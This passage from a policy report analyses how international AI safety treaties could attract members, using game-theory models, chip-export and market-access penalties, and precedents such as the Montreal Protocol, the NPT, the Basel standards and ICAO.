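where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible AI development, α is the yearly rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If g is a half, α is 50% and β is 30%, the risk has to be at least 10% a year. Faster safety research lowers this figure, because slowing down then costs less. It isn't enough by itself to prevent a race, since each firm must also resist the temptation to pull ahead.

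Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Unlike the firms in their model, a government can value beating its rival for its own sake. But hidden progress is a problem for both firms and states. If a firm can keep its newest model secret for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about the models developers use internally, which rules on products for sale don't cover.

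## Proposals that would give states a reason to join

A state outside a safety treaty still gets most of the safety the treaty produces. A club tries to persuade such a state to join by tying membership to a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, such as trade or advanced chips. If the state would lose more by going without that benefit than it would gain by free-riding, it is better off joining.

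The ten-state example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each member of the treaty imposes a penalty of t on every outsider. A state that leaves a club of k members still gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 from free-riding, but the k − 1 remaining members now penalise it. It stays if

t ≥ (k − 3)/2

| Penalty imposed by each member | States that join | Penalty borne by each outsider | Total for all ten states |
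|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 173 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 210 |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 305 |
| 3.5 | 10 | – | 500 |

Each extra half unit of penalty brings in another state. At 3.5 units every state joins, so none bears the penalty. The totals treat penalties as a pure loss and assume that members lose nothing by imposing them, which is often untrue.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus worked out a more realistic version for climate change in his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*. Members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus preferred this to a charge on the carbon in each product, partly because it is simpler. A charge on traded carbon would also put little pressure on a government, because most emissions come from things that never cross a border, such as domestic electricity.

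He simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no lasting club did much more than countries would do alone. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% brought in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff had to be roughly 5%, and at $100, even a 10% tariff could not sustain a large club. The cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price, so a small penalty can support only a modest rule.

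The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is doubtful if the outsider is China or the United States. Existing trade law would forbid many such tariffs. Nordhaus proposed amending it to allow them and to ban retaliation, but that would require the agreement of some of the governments the tariffs target. Poor countries that emit very little would face the same tariff as large polluters. Defenders reply that outsiders are already harming the members by polluting, and that a small tariff does less damage than a failed treaty.

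### Four AI proposals

The main AI proposals differ in what they would deny to outsiders. In Trager and colleagues' scheme, an International AI Organization would run certification, and members could refuse AI-based goods from countries that fail it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would deny outsiders advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) would stop the training of more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, which first published it in November 2025. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would have middle powers bar unsafe developers from their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

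| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | LaForge and Orr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Countries that pass certification | Probably US allies at first, without China | A coalition led by the US and China | Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members |
| Obligation | Enforce minimum standards for civilian AI | Regulate frontier training to an international standard and track chips | Stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Require testing before release and independent audits |
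| Verification | The organisation assesses each country's oversight | Remote monitoring, and later inspections of data centres | Chip tracking and checks on how owners use chips | Shared testing facilities and incident monitoring |
| Penalty | Members refuse AI-based goods and may stop exporting chips | No large purchases of the most advanced chips | Legal pressure and disruption of prohibited projects | Developers lose the members' markets |
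| Start | As states agree on risks and standards | In stages, from existing institutes and export controls | When the US and China both agree | With an agenda for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027 |

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. The agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that don't meet the agency's standards. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so nearly all of the chip trade would continue as before. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of who owns these advanced chips.

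MIRI's draft is much stricter, because MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. GPT-4 took about twenty times the draft's limit, by Belfield's figures. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that stops short of a ban. Training above a computing threshold would require audits of the model, its security and the developer's management, and a network of national institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that expects its developers to pass the audits would give up much less by joining this treaty than by joining a ban.

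### What members can withhold

Advanced chips seem the most promising benefit that a club could deny to outsiders. Developers have to keep buying new generations to stay competitive, so a stockpile soon loses its value. Belfield notes that the supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that many steps have only one supplier. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by researchers who want to halt production of chips that can train frontier models, adds that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, so it would be hard to smuggle.

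Finished chips are easier to smuggle. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. According to an estimate in Mint, training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A network of that size therefore couldn't supply a frontier developer, although others may have gone undetected. Outsiders can also use their chips more efficiently. Despite American export controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading ones.

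Access to models is harder to withhold. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that when the American export controls of June 2026 barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Outsiders can also download Chinese models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which argues for more American releases, calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. Exclusion from American models may therefore set an outsider back little more than half a year, provided that Chinese labs keep releasing their best models.

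Trager and colleagues' import restrictions would be hard to enforce, because companies in most industries now use AI somewhere and a customs officer can't see whether a model helped design a car part. Certifying countries rather than companies makes this easier, because the officer only needs to know where the part came from. Members still have to decide which goods count as AI-based. Nordhaus's flat tariff avoids that decision but also applies to goods unrelated to the harm.

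Exclusion can also make outsiders more dangerous, which may increase the harm that the club was meant to prevent. Gomes argues that people who lose access turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models that nobody monitors. He expects more of them to stay within reach of auditors if they can use subsidised, monitored cloud computing instead.

### What the United States and China would gain

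Access to chips could attract Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, which already controls much of the supply. The United States would have to gain from other countries' restraint or from wider adoption of its own rules. So far the US government has shown little interest in a common regime. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. LaForge and Orr suggest that other countries can put some pressure on American developers by threatening to close their markets. This could change how the developers behave even if the US government doesn't join a common regime.

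Under Belfield's plan, China could get advanced chips if its rules passed the agency's checks. But it would have to let a foreign-led agency monitor its data centres, and its suppliers could still cut it off later. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. The club would then lack one of the two countries whose developers matter most.

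The law professor Peter Salib proposes a larger threat in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). He argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin similarly expects stronger export controls to help American negotiators. But China could retaliate, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers need.

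The penalty needed to persuade a state to join depends on how much it expects to gain by racing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if victory is worth 1.5, a leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 1.08 by racing and 1 from the treaty, so a penalty just above 0.08 would be enough to make it join. If victory were worth 3, racing would be worth 2.16, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.16, which is more than the treaty itself is worth. Trade sanctions large enough to impose that loss on a major power would probably also badly hurt the countries imposing them.

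ChinaTalk suggests that the United States may need a deal less than it thinks. Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods, and would be an estimated 13 to 14 months behind without them. If American labs delayed the release of each new model by another six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait longer to learn from it. On this view, the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. The estimate is uncertain, and regulating alone would not address the risks from Chinese models, but the finding weakens the argument that American restraint has to wait for a treaty.

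Some authors think the United States and China would both gain from restraint anyway. Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), and build on this in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026). A MIRI researcher points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder too. If both governments believed this, the race would be a trust dilemma and a treaty would need hardly any penalties.

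Neither government seems convinced enough to accept a ban, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. There is more agreement on which models deserve scrutiny. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a Chinese framework and an American draft bill with similar computing thresholds, around 10^26 operations. This similarity would help a treaty on testing much more than one that capped training far below that level. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared non-proliferation, verified limits and a single international developer, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

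### Who pays for enforcement

A tariff brings in revenue, and a small one can leave the members better off at the outsider's expense, so they have some reason to carry out the threat. A ban on chip exports loses money instead. If a supplier sells an outsider $10 billion of chips a year and half of that is profit, the ban costs the supplier $5 billion a year. The supplier's country bears most of that loss, while every country shares the extra safety.

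This creates another free-riding problem among the suppliers. If the Netherlands refuses to sell lithography machines to an outsider and that alone stops it from making advanced chips, Japan can go on selling the outsider other equipment without weakening the ban. Each supplier would therefore rather another country gave up its sales. Members could deal with this by requiring all suppliers to stop selling at the same time, or by compensating those that lose most.

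Detecting violations is probably cheaper. Under Belfield's plan, inspectors could check a random sample of chips. They could also send a chip a coded question and time the answer, since a slow reply suggests that somebody has moved it. LaForge and Orr's plan needs testers, but the members could share the cost. If a developer refuses the tests, however, the members' own citizens lose its products.

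The largest drawback of MIRI's agreement is that useful models would go untrained. American and Chinese companies would lose future profits, and patients elsewhere might wait longer for new drugs. The coalition would also have to stop prohibited projects in countries that never joined. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would oblige members to assist such enforcement or at least not impede it. Most of the enforcement would presumably fall to the United States and China, since few other states could disrupt a large project abroad.

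### Whether states without developers would accept the hierarchy

Computing power is already distributed very unequally. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have AI chips available. A chip club could make this division permanent by letting the states that already have chips decide who else may get them.

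Belfield acknowledges that critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same complaint about nuclear weapons, and that the UAE or Saudi Arabia could resent limits on their purchases. He replies that the agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI through training, computing infrastructure and joint projects. How convincing this is depends on how much money is available. He mentions a French proposal for a €500 million international fund for AI in the public interest. Divided among a hundred countries, the fund would give each a single payment of €5 million, far less than the $84 million a year that IFP estimates one testing centre would cost.

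Threatening to withhold chips would put little pressure on a country with no large data centres. Such a country has no frontier developers to regulate either, so membership would demand little of it unless the club also required it to avoid Chinese technology. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries that depend on Chinese goods and investment to refuse to divide into two economic blocs. If Chinese firms offer them cheaper models or build their roads, an American-led club would have to offer something comparable. Two rival clubs might offer such countries better terms, but neither could do much to pressure them into joining.

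Trager and colleagues' plan would create a different hierarchy, with countries that have a competent regulator above those that don't. Kenya could fail certification because it couldn't afford inspectors, even if its companies had done nothing dangerous. A certification club would have to pay for such countries' regulators or let another member provide oversight on their behalf. LaForge and Orr would put middle powers in charge of their own rules, which should appeal to India or Brazil. Smaller countries might still have little say. Many governments would rather create new rules through the UN, where Singapore and Türkiye proposed conventions in September 2026, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

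MIRI's agreement would formally treat all countries alike, since each would forgo more capable models, but in practice the two leading powers would police the rest. A small state might still accept this if it thought superintelligence would kill its citizens, because it couldn't by itself stop either power from building it.

### Paying states to join and deciding when a treaty starts

Members can also pay reluctant states to join. If nine states in the ten-state example have already joined, the tenth loses 31.5 by joining, while each of the nine gains 8.5. The nine could cover that loss by paying 3.5 each, and each would still be 5 better off.

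But the ten states are identical, so each of the nine could threaten to leave and demand the same payment. To give every state what it would get by being the only one to leave, the treaty would have to produce 815, and it produces only 500. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments can enlarge a pollution treaty if some members first commit to staying. Payments also work better when states are plainly unequal, because a state with few developers can't credibly claim to lose as much as one with many.

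Access to AI may be a better incentive than cash. Members could give a poorer country time on a supervised cloud service and suspend that access if the country broke the rules, whereas they couldn't take back a downloaded model or money already spent. But a computing subsidy would give the United States little reason to join. The states that benefit from its restraint would have to offer it something else, perhaps easier access to their markets or support for its security policies.

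In a club, a minimum-participation clause, which delays a treaty until enough states have ratified it, also makes the penalty for staying out large enough to matter. Suppose a state earns $5 billion a year from exporting AI-based goods, at the same rate on every sale, and can't replace any buyers it loses. Meeting the club's rules would cost it $1 billion. If members that buy 10% of those exports shut it out, it loses $500 million and stays outside. If they buy 30%, it loses $1.5 billion and joins. The club should wait until its members buy at least a fifth of the exports.

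The clause has to count the right states, because fifty countries without chips or large markets could ratify a treaty and have almost nothing to withhold. For Belfield's agreement, the essential members are the main chip suppliers. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that the United States, Japan and South Korea were among ten signatories of a November declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and that the Netherlands was expected to follow. Taiwan was not on the list. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, so a chip treaty might have to bind its manufacturers in some other way. The declaration concerns theft and illicit transfers, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (The National, 2026), so it doesn't yet make access depend on rules for developers.

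If a treaty names states that must join before it takes effect, each of them has a veto. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't. An AI treaty could instead set a separate membership threshold for starting each task. Shared testing is useful with three members, while a limit on training should probably wait until both the United States and China have joined.

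### Whether a threatened state joins voluntarily

A state that joins to avoid losing its chips still chooses to join, but the members have made staying out worse, so its choice no longer shows that it prefers the common regime to being left alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than they would be in the normal course of events. By that test, Belfield's agreement could be an offer to one state and a threat to another. When Belfield wrote in 2024, American controls already denied China the most advanced chips, so a conditional route to them would have been an offer. For the UAE, which is planning a huge AI campus with the United States, having to accept new rules to keep buying chips would be a threat.

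Whether membership is voluntary also depends on the kind of pressure used. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state accepted it under an unlawful threat of force, but has no equivalent rule for economic pressure. A club that refuses to trade with outsiders can therefore call its membership voluntary much more plausibly than one that threatens to bomb their data centres. MIRI's plan to disrupt prohibited projects may or may not be compatible with voluntary membership, depending on the means of disruption and on whether the coalition used the threat of it to obtain signatures.

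Defenders of clubs can reasonably reply that an outsider with a dangerous developer already imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and that members have no general duty to sell it chips. Governments also use this kind of leverage without a treaty. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that Washington lifted its June restrictions on American models after informal negotiations. A club with published conditions and a right of appeal would be less arbitrary. The reply is weaker when governments honestly disagree about the danger, because a state that thinks superintelligence is decades away would bear the burden of rules based on other governments' fears.

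A strong penalty can also make a regime too large. Suppose joining would cost a state $30 million a year because the rules suit it badly, but would give the other members $20 million of extra safety. Joining would lower total welfare by $10 million, so the state should stay out. But if the members threaten it with a $40 million penalty, it joins. They gain $20 million without carrying out the threat, so they have an incentive to set the penalty too high.

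The right penalty in this example is $20 million, the value of the safety that the others lose when the state stays out. A state would then join only if its own loss from joining was smaller. In the treaty, members could cap the penalty at the value of the safety lost and restrict it to rules on harm that crosses borders, so that nobody could use chip access to impose rules on political content. They would still have to agree on how much harm an outsider does, and a government that expects an escaped agent to cause a global catastrophe would consider almost any penalty too small.

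## How other common regimes gained members

The common regimes for ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear weapons, banks and aircraft each began with a minority of countries and now cover most of the world. Countries that stayed out of each one gave something up.

| Regime | Members | What joining costs | What it brings | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987), on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 46 signatories at first, 198 parties now | Phasing out the chemicals | Trade in them with other members, plus money and extra time for developing countries | Governments report yearly, and scientists sample the air |
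| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, in force since 1970) | Over 40 at first, 191 now | Giving up nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one by 1967 | Civilian nuclear help and the same promise from rivals | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Basel banking standards (1988) | 12 countries at first, 27 jurisdictions now, with many more copying the rules | Banks must fund more of their lending with shareholders' money | Easier access to foreign lenders and markets | Other members, who publish grades |
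| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 1947) | 26 at first, 193 now | Running a competent safety authority | Other countries accept its certificates and its airlines | ICAO auditors, who publish scores |

### Trade limits and money in the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. As with carbon dioxide, a tonne does the same damage wherever it is released, and in the ten-state model a treaty on such a gas keeps only three members. Yet the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, had 46 signatories and later 197 parties, according to *Status of Ratification*, a table from Taiwan's National Development Council. The *Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard*, from the environmental institute IGSD, now lists 198.

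The Montreal Protocol made staying out less attractive. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the aim was to prevent producers from moving to countries outside the treaty. An outsider without its own CFC factories would also lose most of its suppliers. In 1990 the members gave developing countries more time and created a Multilateral Fund to help them switch to other chemicals. China and India, which had not signed the original treaty, joined in 1991 and 1992.

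The trade limits and the fund arrived so close together that we can't fully separate their effects using accession dates. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Algeria joined in October 1992 and Antigua and Barbuda in December, just before members stopped exporting to outsiders, which suggests that the coming ban may have prompted them. But Albania waited until 1999, Afghanistan until 2004 and Andorra until 2009, so the threat of losing supplies didn't persuade every state to join right away.

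Some countries would have cut CFCs without any treaty. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the benefits of a phase-out would exceed its costs for the United States even if it acted alone, mostly because it would prevent skin cancer. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts largely matched what countries were already willing to do. The trade limits and the fund probably mattered more for later members, which had less to gain from acting alone. No study seems to cleanly measure how much each contributed.

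Members report their production and trade every year, as *What is the Montreal Protocol?* describes. A member could leave illegal production out of its reports, but the emissions would still show up in measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, although members reported making almost none. Researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

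### What the NPT changed and what states would have done anyway

The NPT is almost as widely accepted. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) puts its membership at 191. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't confirm it. China and France, which the treaty allows to keep their weapons, stayed out until 1992. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

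Security guarantees, mostly from alliances rather than the treaty, persuaded some states to join. Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb more easily because the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea ratified in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to give up a weapons programme and Canada was negotiating to sell it a reactor. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined in 1994 after receiving security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia's later invasions of Ukraine give other governments reason to trust such assurances less.

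Civilian nuclear help was also an incentive to join, but suppliers didn't always deny it to outsiders. In 2008 they exempted India from their export restrictions even though it had tested nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. Members of a club for AI chips could likewise be tempted to exempt an outsider that was a large customer or a useful ally.

The NPT's record is hard to interpret because countries chose whether to join. Suppose 150 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join, while ten that want them stay out. No member would build a bomb, but the treaty would have changed nothing. South Africa shows this can happen. It dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991, so membership confirmed a decision the government had already made.

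CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), who compiled the list, tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

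If that difference is causal, membership cut the chance by more than four-fifths. The main doubt is that a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions, so two countries that look alike in the data may have very different aims. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Their study is probably the best available evidence that a voluntary treaty on a dangerous technology can restrain its members, rather than just attract states that were already restrained.

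It is much weaker evidence about the leading powers, because the treaty let them keep their weapons. They promised to pursue disarmament, but without a deadline. An AI treaty on the same pattern would let the United States and China keep their most capable models and ask all other states to forgo such models. It might attract many members and still fail to regulate the developers that matter most.

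Iran's case shows how membership can lose its appeal. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By November the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's uranium at the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador said his country would not give inspectors detailed information about its sites while under threat of bombing, according to *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, a report by the Iranian agency Mehr News.

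An Iranian parliamentary spokesman complained that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) "has brought us no benefit", according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. On 23 November the head of parliament's security committee said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave, but Vesti.bg's report on his statement (2026) mentions no such decision. Governments might have similar fears about an AI treaty. A list of data centres would help inspectors, but it would also help an enemy choose targets, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to withhold it.

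### Why countries copy banking rules they didn't write

A committee of central banks and bank supervisors writes the Basel standards, and each country can put them into its own law without signing a treaty. The most important ones concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders. If a bank lends $100 million and $8 million of that is capital, it can lose up to $8 million before depositors or other lenders lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers generally regard it as an expensive way to fund loans.

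Countries negotiated the first Basel agreement on bank capital in large part to protect their banks' access to foreign markets. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on capital rules for their own banks and signaled that they might apply them to foreign banks operating there. This gave Japan and other countries a strong reason to negotiate a common standard, which the Basel Committee adopted in 1988. The committee then had 12 member countries, and it expanded to 27 jurisdictions in 2009.

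The rules have spread far beyond the committee's members. GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds* reports that 112 countries had adopted or planned to adopt the second version, up from 106 in 2008. At least 85 of them must have been outside the committee, with no vote on the rules. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), a collection of case studies edited by Emily Jones, found that many governments adopted the rules to reassure foreign investors and regulators, even when the rules suited local banks badly. That fits the idea of market pressure. But the governments also saved themselves the work of writing their own rules, and it is hard to determine from case studies how much each motive mattered.

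The members themselves have often adopted the rules late. According to an earlier count in *Uneven Basel rule adoption threatens regulatory arbitrage*, Mexico had yet to adopt nine of the 13 rules then due, China eight and the United States seven. Only Saudi Arabia had adopted them all. The final parts of the third version, Basel III, were due in January 2023, but in October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) reported that the main ones were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions. According to Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework*, the EU and Britain waited to see what the United States would do, since stricter rules at home could put their banks at a disadvantage.

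Members of the Basel Committee review one another's rules and publish grades, but nobody can fine a country for a poor grade. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain got the second-highest grade on a rule about stable funding. Reviews also come late. The committee began assessing how members had adopted the revised capital rules only at the end of 2025, almost three years after the deadline.

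Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) quotes an industry speaker who blamed partial or inconsistent application of the rules for risks exposed by the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. Silicon Valley Bank supports this reasonably well, because the United States had exempted banks of its size from some of the liquidity rules. Credit Suisse is a poor example, because Swiss authorities said days before its rescue in 2023 that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. A country can apply a common rule faithfully and still be unprotected if the rule doesn't cover the danger.

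### Aviation and members without capacity

ICAO grew from 26 members in 1947 to 193 today, by its own count, though the Soviet Union joined only in 1970. Membership itself requires little, but it is hard to run an authority that can license pilots, inspect aircraft and ground an unsafe airline. In return, other members accept a country's certificates as long as it meets ICAO's minimum standards.

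Governments grant each other the rights to fly particular routes mostly through separate agreements, but a country can lose the use of those rights if others distrust its oversight. After ICAO auditors found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. Thailand reorganised its regulator and reviewed its airlines' certificates, and ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. ICAO makes this kind of pressure easier by publishing each country's scores and giving the technical findings to all members, according to its *Safety audit results*.

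Many members still can't do what they have promised. By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 states, and their average score for putting its oversight requirements into effect was 67.71% (ICAO, 2025). Fifty-four scored below 60%. The weakest technical area was accident investigation, at 56%, and states were also poor at fixing problems they already knew about. Nine urgent safety concerns remained open in six states, including Russia. Six members, including Somalia and Tuvalu, had never been audited. These missing audits affect few international flights, because the audited states oversee 99% of international traffic, according to ICAO.

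Scores can also fall. ICAO compared 42 results from 2022 to 2024 with earlier ones and found that 25 had risen, by an average of 11 points, and 17 had fallen, by an average of 17 points. It carried out only 36 full audits in those three years. At that pace, auditing every member would take about 16 years, although shorter visits and document checks fill part of the gap. States also sometimes postpone their audits. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports seven postponements in 2025, alongside 20 completed activities. It also describes training auditors to tell whether a safety procedure is actually used or only written down.

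Countries can improve by putting in the effort or sharing the work. Nigeria's score rose from 70% to 91% by April 2026, according to figures from its airport authority in African Pilot (2026). Five small Caribbean states share one regional authority for safety oversight, which would be a sensible model for countries that want to take part in AI oversight but can't afford a testing centre.

It is harder to say whether ICAO's audits have saved lives. ICAO compared the number of fatal accidents since the audits began in 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. Accidents fell well below the projection even though traffic grew. But aircraft and pilot training also improved, and ICAO credits several efforts besides the audits.

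### How well each comparison fits frontier AI

The four regimes resemble frontier AI in different ways:

| | Suppliers | Ease of detecting violations | Military value | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | A few large chemical companies | High, because air samples reveal emissions | Very low | Slow |
| Nuclear weapons | Few suppliers of enrichment technology | Moderate, with inspectors on site | Very high | Slow |
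| Banking | Thousands of banks, about 30 of them globally important | Moderate, through banks' accounts | Low | Moderate |
| Civil aviation | Two makers of most large airliners, but hundreds of airlines | High for crashes, lower for poor oversight | Low for airliners, and the rules leave out military aircraft | Slow |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers, and even fewer makers of advanced chips | Low for stolen weights and internal use, higher for large data centres | High, and hard to separate from civilian use | New models every few months |

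The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for restricting the supply of chips, since a few suppliers could cut off outsiders, but it is a poor guide to how states would respond. Companies had substitutes for CFCs, and a country that kept making them gained no power over its neighbours. Nobody has a substitute for a frontier model, and a government cut off from chips may conclude that it needs its own supply.

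For limits on training and the protection of model weights, the NPT is the closest comparison, because military advantage gives states a reason to cheat. Uranium is easier to inspect, however, because inspectors can weigh it to check whether any is missing, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, on nuclear verification, points out that an agreement's viability may depend on detecting violations in time as well as on detecting them at all. Enriching enough uranium for a first bomb has usually taken a new programme years, while a developer can train a model and put it to use within months.

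Basel is most useful as a model for technical standards. The countries with the leading firms could write common rules, and others could copy them without a treaty. But the market pressure behind Basel would probably be weaker for AI. Lenders care whether a bank is sound because they may lose their own money. A company that buys an AI model has less reason to care about a breach like the one in Australia, which harmed a third party. Basel's timetable would also be far too slow. Members completed Basel III in 2017, and some still hadn't put all of it into law in 2026.

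Aviation is the strongest of the four comparisons for testing, approval and incident investigation. Countries can accept an aircraft certificate issued by another country if they trust its regulator. States could also join without opening their air forces to inspection, because civilian aircraft were separated from military ones. Frontier AI can't be divided as cleanly, because the same model can write software for a bank or plan an attack on one. Aviation also differs from AI in that an approved aircraft design stays much the same for years, and a crash is far harder to miss than the Medicare breach was.

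All four regimes had strong American support from the beginning, an advantage that a common AI regime lacks. All four also succeeded in attracting members, so they can't show how often such attempts fail. Treaties can gain members without the leading powers. About 160 countries belong to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, China and Russia have never joined. But those three hold some of the world's largest stockpiles, which the treaty doesn't require them to destroy.

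## Which common AI rules states have joined so far

The EU's AI Act is the only common AI regime that can fine a developer. States outside the EU have joined one treaty, one network of testing institutes and a series of declarations. None of these lets one country inspect another's developers or penalise a government that does too little.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Its members had spent two years negotiating the text with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

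A state that ratifies the convention must take legal or other measures that match how severe and how likely the risks are. The Greek news site Newsbeast reports that these must include specific steps to protect elections and democratic institutions. People whose rights an AI system violates must also have a way to seek a legal remedy.

The convention has wide exemptions. A state doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, and the convention doesn't cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Governments could argue either way about whether the research exemption covers an internal test like the one behind the Medicare breach.

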